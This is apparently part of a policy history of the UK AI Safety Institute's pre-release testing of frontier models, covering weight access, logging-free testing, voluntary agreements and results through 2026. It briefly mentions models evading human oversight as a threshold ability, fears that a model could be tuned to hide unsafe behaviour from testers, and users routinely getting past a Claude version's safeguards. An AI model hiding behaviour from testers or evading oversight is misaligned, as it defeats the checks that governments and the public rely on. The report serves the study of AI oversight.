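Testers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings and retrain it, which may uncover abilities it does not show in conversation. According to TIME, the government asked for full access to the weights, and the companies refused to consider the request. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others, including undemocratic ones, would demand the same. Officials then realised they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request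 and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

On 8 November, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government was not asking for full access to the weights "at this stage", because testers needed a model only in the form the public would get. He presented this as a choice and did not mention that the government had ever asked for more. TIME also reported that the tests did not require weights, but described the outcome as a retreat.

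Press reports from that autumn support TIME's account. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023) cites a Financial Times report of 29 September that British officials were negotiating with companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to examine the internal operations of their models. Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*, which summarises the same report, includes model weights among the things the government wanted to inspect. The dispute therefore seems to have lasted more than three months after Sunak's speech, longer than TIME suggests.

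By then Ilott had been the Taskforce's director for at least three weeks. His team would use whatever access the negotiators obtained, so he very likely had a view on what the team needed. But neither summary mentions him, and it is unclear whether he took part in the talks.

Clifford told the committee that the government sought the same access to a model that its users would have. If the public would use the model as a chatbot, officials should be able to test it as a chatbot. If customers could fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, officials should be able to do the same. If a company planned to publish the whole model, officials needed all of it. This rule is sensible for ordinary users, but it does not cover a thief who steals the weights of a model that the company meant to keep private.

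In January 2025 Geoffrey Irving, the AI Safety Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the government would ask for the model weights again, and "more intensely", if it needed them. At that time the institute lacked the equipment and expertise to study them.

Some researchers also worried that, because the tests ran on the companies' own servers, company staff might see them and adjust a model to hide its unsafe behaviour. According to TIME, the compromise was that the companies would not log the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not type classified information into the models. Irving said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gave detailed help with the first could do the same with the second.

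After the summit, Clifford confirmed to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the access agreements with the three companies provided for "logging-free access". When an MP asked whether a model might learn from the government's tests, he replied that the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future version. Sunak had announced the companies' promise in June, but Clifford said the agreements were very complex and still being negotiated.

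### The statement of 2 November

On the summit's second day, the group that met under Sunak issued a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments in the group were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, together with the European Union.

Clifford told MPs that nine companies had signed up: seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, plus the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. The statement lists ten names, but Google and Google DeepMind belong to the same company, so Clifford's count is right. The nine were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* also gives nine names, but only because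 it leaves out xAI and lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.

It is harder to confirm what the companies promised. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called the result a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.

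The text is weaker than either description. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They accepted that developers were responsible for safety testing, and that governments had a growing role in making sure outside evaluations took place before and after release. The governments planned to invest in their own testing, share results where they safely could, and develop common standards. But the companies did not explicitly promise to hand over any model or set a date for doing so. In the UK government's press release, Hassabis and Amodei welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, but neither mentioned giving it access to models.

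The governments also described their role as overseeing the evaluation of models "developed within their countries". Most of the nine companies were American, so this wording gave the US government a stronger claim than the British government to oversee the tests. The statement still preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models used in their countries.

The agreement was voluntary because the government had no law to enforce it and did not want one yet. Mian told MPs that the department saw no need for an AI bill because it had not seen evidence that existing regulators needed more powers. Clifford said of the companies, "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," but he believed they had agreed in good faith.

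He gave two reasons for involving governments: private companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them, and commercial pressure would make thorough testing harder. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but for its next model, every month of testing would be a month without sales. That pressure also counts against relying on a voluntary promise, since it could lead a company to skip the government's tests or cut them short. At the summit, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called voluntary commitments good but thought they would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

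In February 2024 the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report summarised by China Daily. People close to them pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the results.

### Ilott's account of the testing

Ilott's fullest public statement on testing is *Our First Year*, a November 2024 essay he wrote with Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer. They explained what they thought testing was for, but not how the government had obtained the companies' promises.

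They argued that governments should measure the risks of AI instead of arguing about them. "AI safety isn't sci-fi", Ilott and Leung wrote. If people feared that models could help with cyber-attacks, resist human control or manipulate populations, the institute should test whether they could. It had evaluated 16 models in its first year, using a combination of methods because no single test was enough:

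- **Automated benchmarks** put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick measure of its abilities.
- **Red-teaming** has experts on a particular threat probe a model in depth through realistic scenarios.
- **Human uplift studies** resemble clinical trials. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, and researchers measure whether it makes them better at the task.

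Nobody had run an uplift study for the cyber research before the summit.

Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates", that the institute never endorsed a model as safe, and that the companies were "ultimately responsible" for their own models. Irving explained the scientific reason to TIME, saying that evaluations were not yet good enough to rule out every risk. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much more informative than one that finds nothing.

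In their view, the tests were meant to help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene". That required agreement on which abilities were unacceptable. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 28 international partners had agreed that, without suitable safeguards, models should not have certain abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight. Sixteen companies at the summit had also promised to identify, assess and manage their models' risks. The institute was now trying to define exact thresholds. It had also published Inspect, its testing software, so that other governments and developers could run similar tests.

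Ilott and Leung ended by welcoming the new Labour government's plan to give the institute a basis in law, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed in the long term. They seem to have thought that the voluntary system they were running would not be enough.

At a standards summit on 18 March 2025, Ilott said that developers submitted their models because they wanted to know about problems, and that the institute had no power to compel them (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). His explanation is plausible, since a company would usually rather learn of a dangerous flaw before its customers do. But it also suggests that cooperation will be least reliable when a company expects the findings to delay an important release.

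On the *Testimonials* page of No10 Innovation Fellows, a scheme that places technical specialists in government, Ilott praised a fellow for leading the institute's work on "the world's first pre-deployment testing of a frontier AI system". He did not name the model or give a date. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because OpenAI and its contractors had tested GPT-4 before release, as Clifford told MPs. He presumably meant the first such test by a government.

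His more recent views are harder to find. WIG advertised a 29 April 2026 briefing with him on the government's AI plans, and London Tech Week listed him as a speaker that June, but there seems to be no public record of what he said at either event.

### How much access the institute got

By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute was already testing models before their release, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). Three months later, however, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited recent press reports that three of the four major developers (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the access it had requested to their latest models. It does not name the developer that complied. This may have been Google, because TIME later reported that the AI Safety Institute had tested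 Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also doubted that the access was good enough. Testers could usually only send prompts to a model and could not see its training data. A company could also change a model after the test and give the public a different version. The researchers concluded that testing would be meaningful only if the AI Safety Institute or a regulator could block a release, as regulators can with medicines. That may go too far, since a government can also use test results to prepare its own defences, but it is a fair objection to treating the tests as a check on the companies.

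Access had improved by the end of 2024. TIME counted at least three models that the institute had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ilott and Leung did not say how many of the 16 models the institute had tested before release, and the number may have been small.

Outsiders could rarely see the results. The AI Security Institute says the first ones it published, in May 2024, came from models that were already public. Ilott and Leung said some findings were too sensitive to release. But TIME noted that the institute often did not disclose whether a company had acted on its findings either, which makes it hard to tell whether the tests made the models safer. The institute sometimes published more, as when it and its American counterpart reported that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards of a version of Claude they had jointly tested.

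The minister Narayan (2025) told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, all in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI reported that month that they had worked with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards. But civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was getting around its commitments through a new way of releasing models, according to Hersey (2025) in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*.

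The best evidence that the voluntary system can work came in April 2026. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. According to The Star, the British institute was the only government body outside the US to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also had early access to another Anthropic model, Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

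CEPA's 2026 commentary *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports recent agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on testing before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute had discussed the same four developers two years earlier. The commentary does not list the other five companies at Sunak's session, though they may have their own arrangements.

Chinese developers were never part of the agreement, and their models are catching up. The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Early access to the American models therefore gives the government only a few months' warning before similar abilities become freely available.

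Access still appears to be voluntary in late 2026, two years after Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan for a law. In April, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments for AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered that the institute's role was to build evidence and inform the government's decisions. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that on 12 October he announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government was considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents. But the government did not announce a duty to submit models for testing, and Narayan instead appealed to developers not to release systems whose risks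 they could not adequately control.
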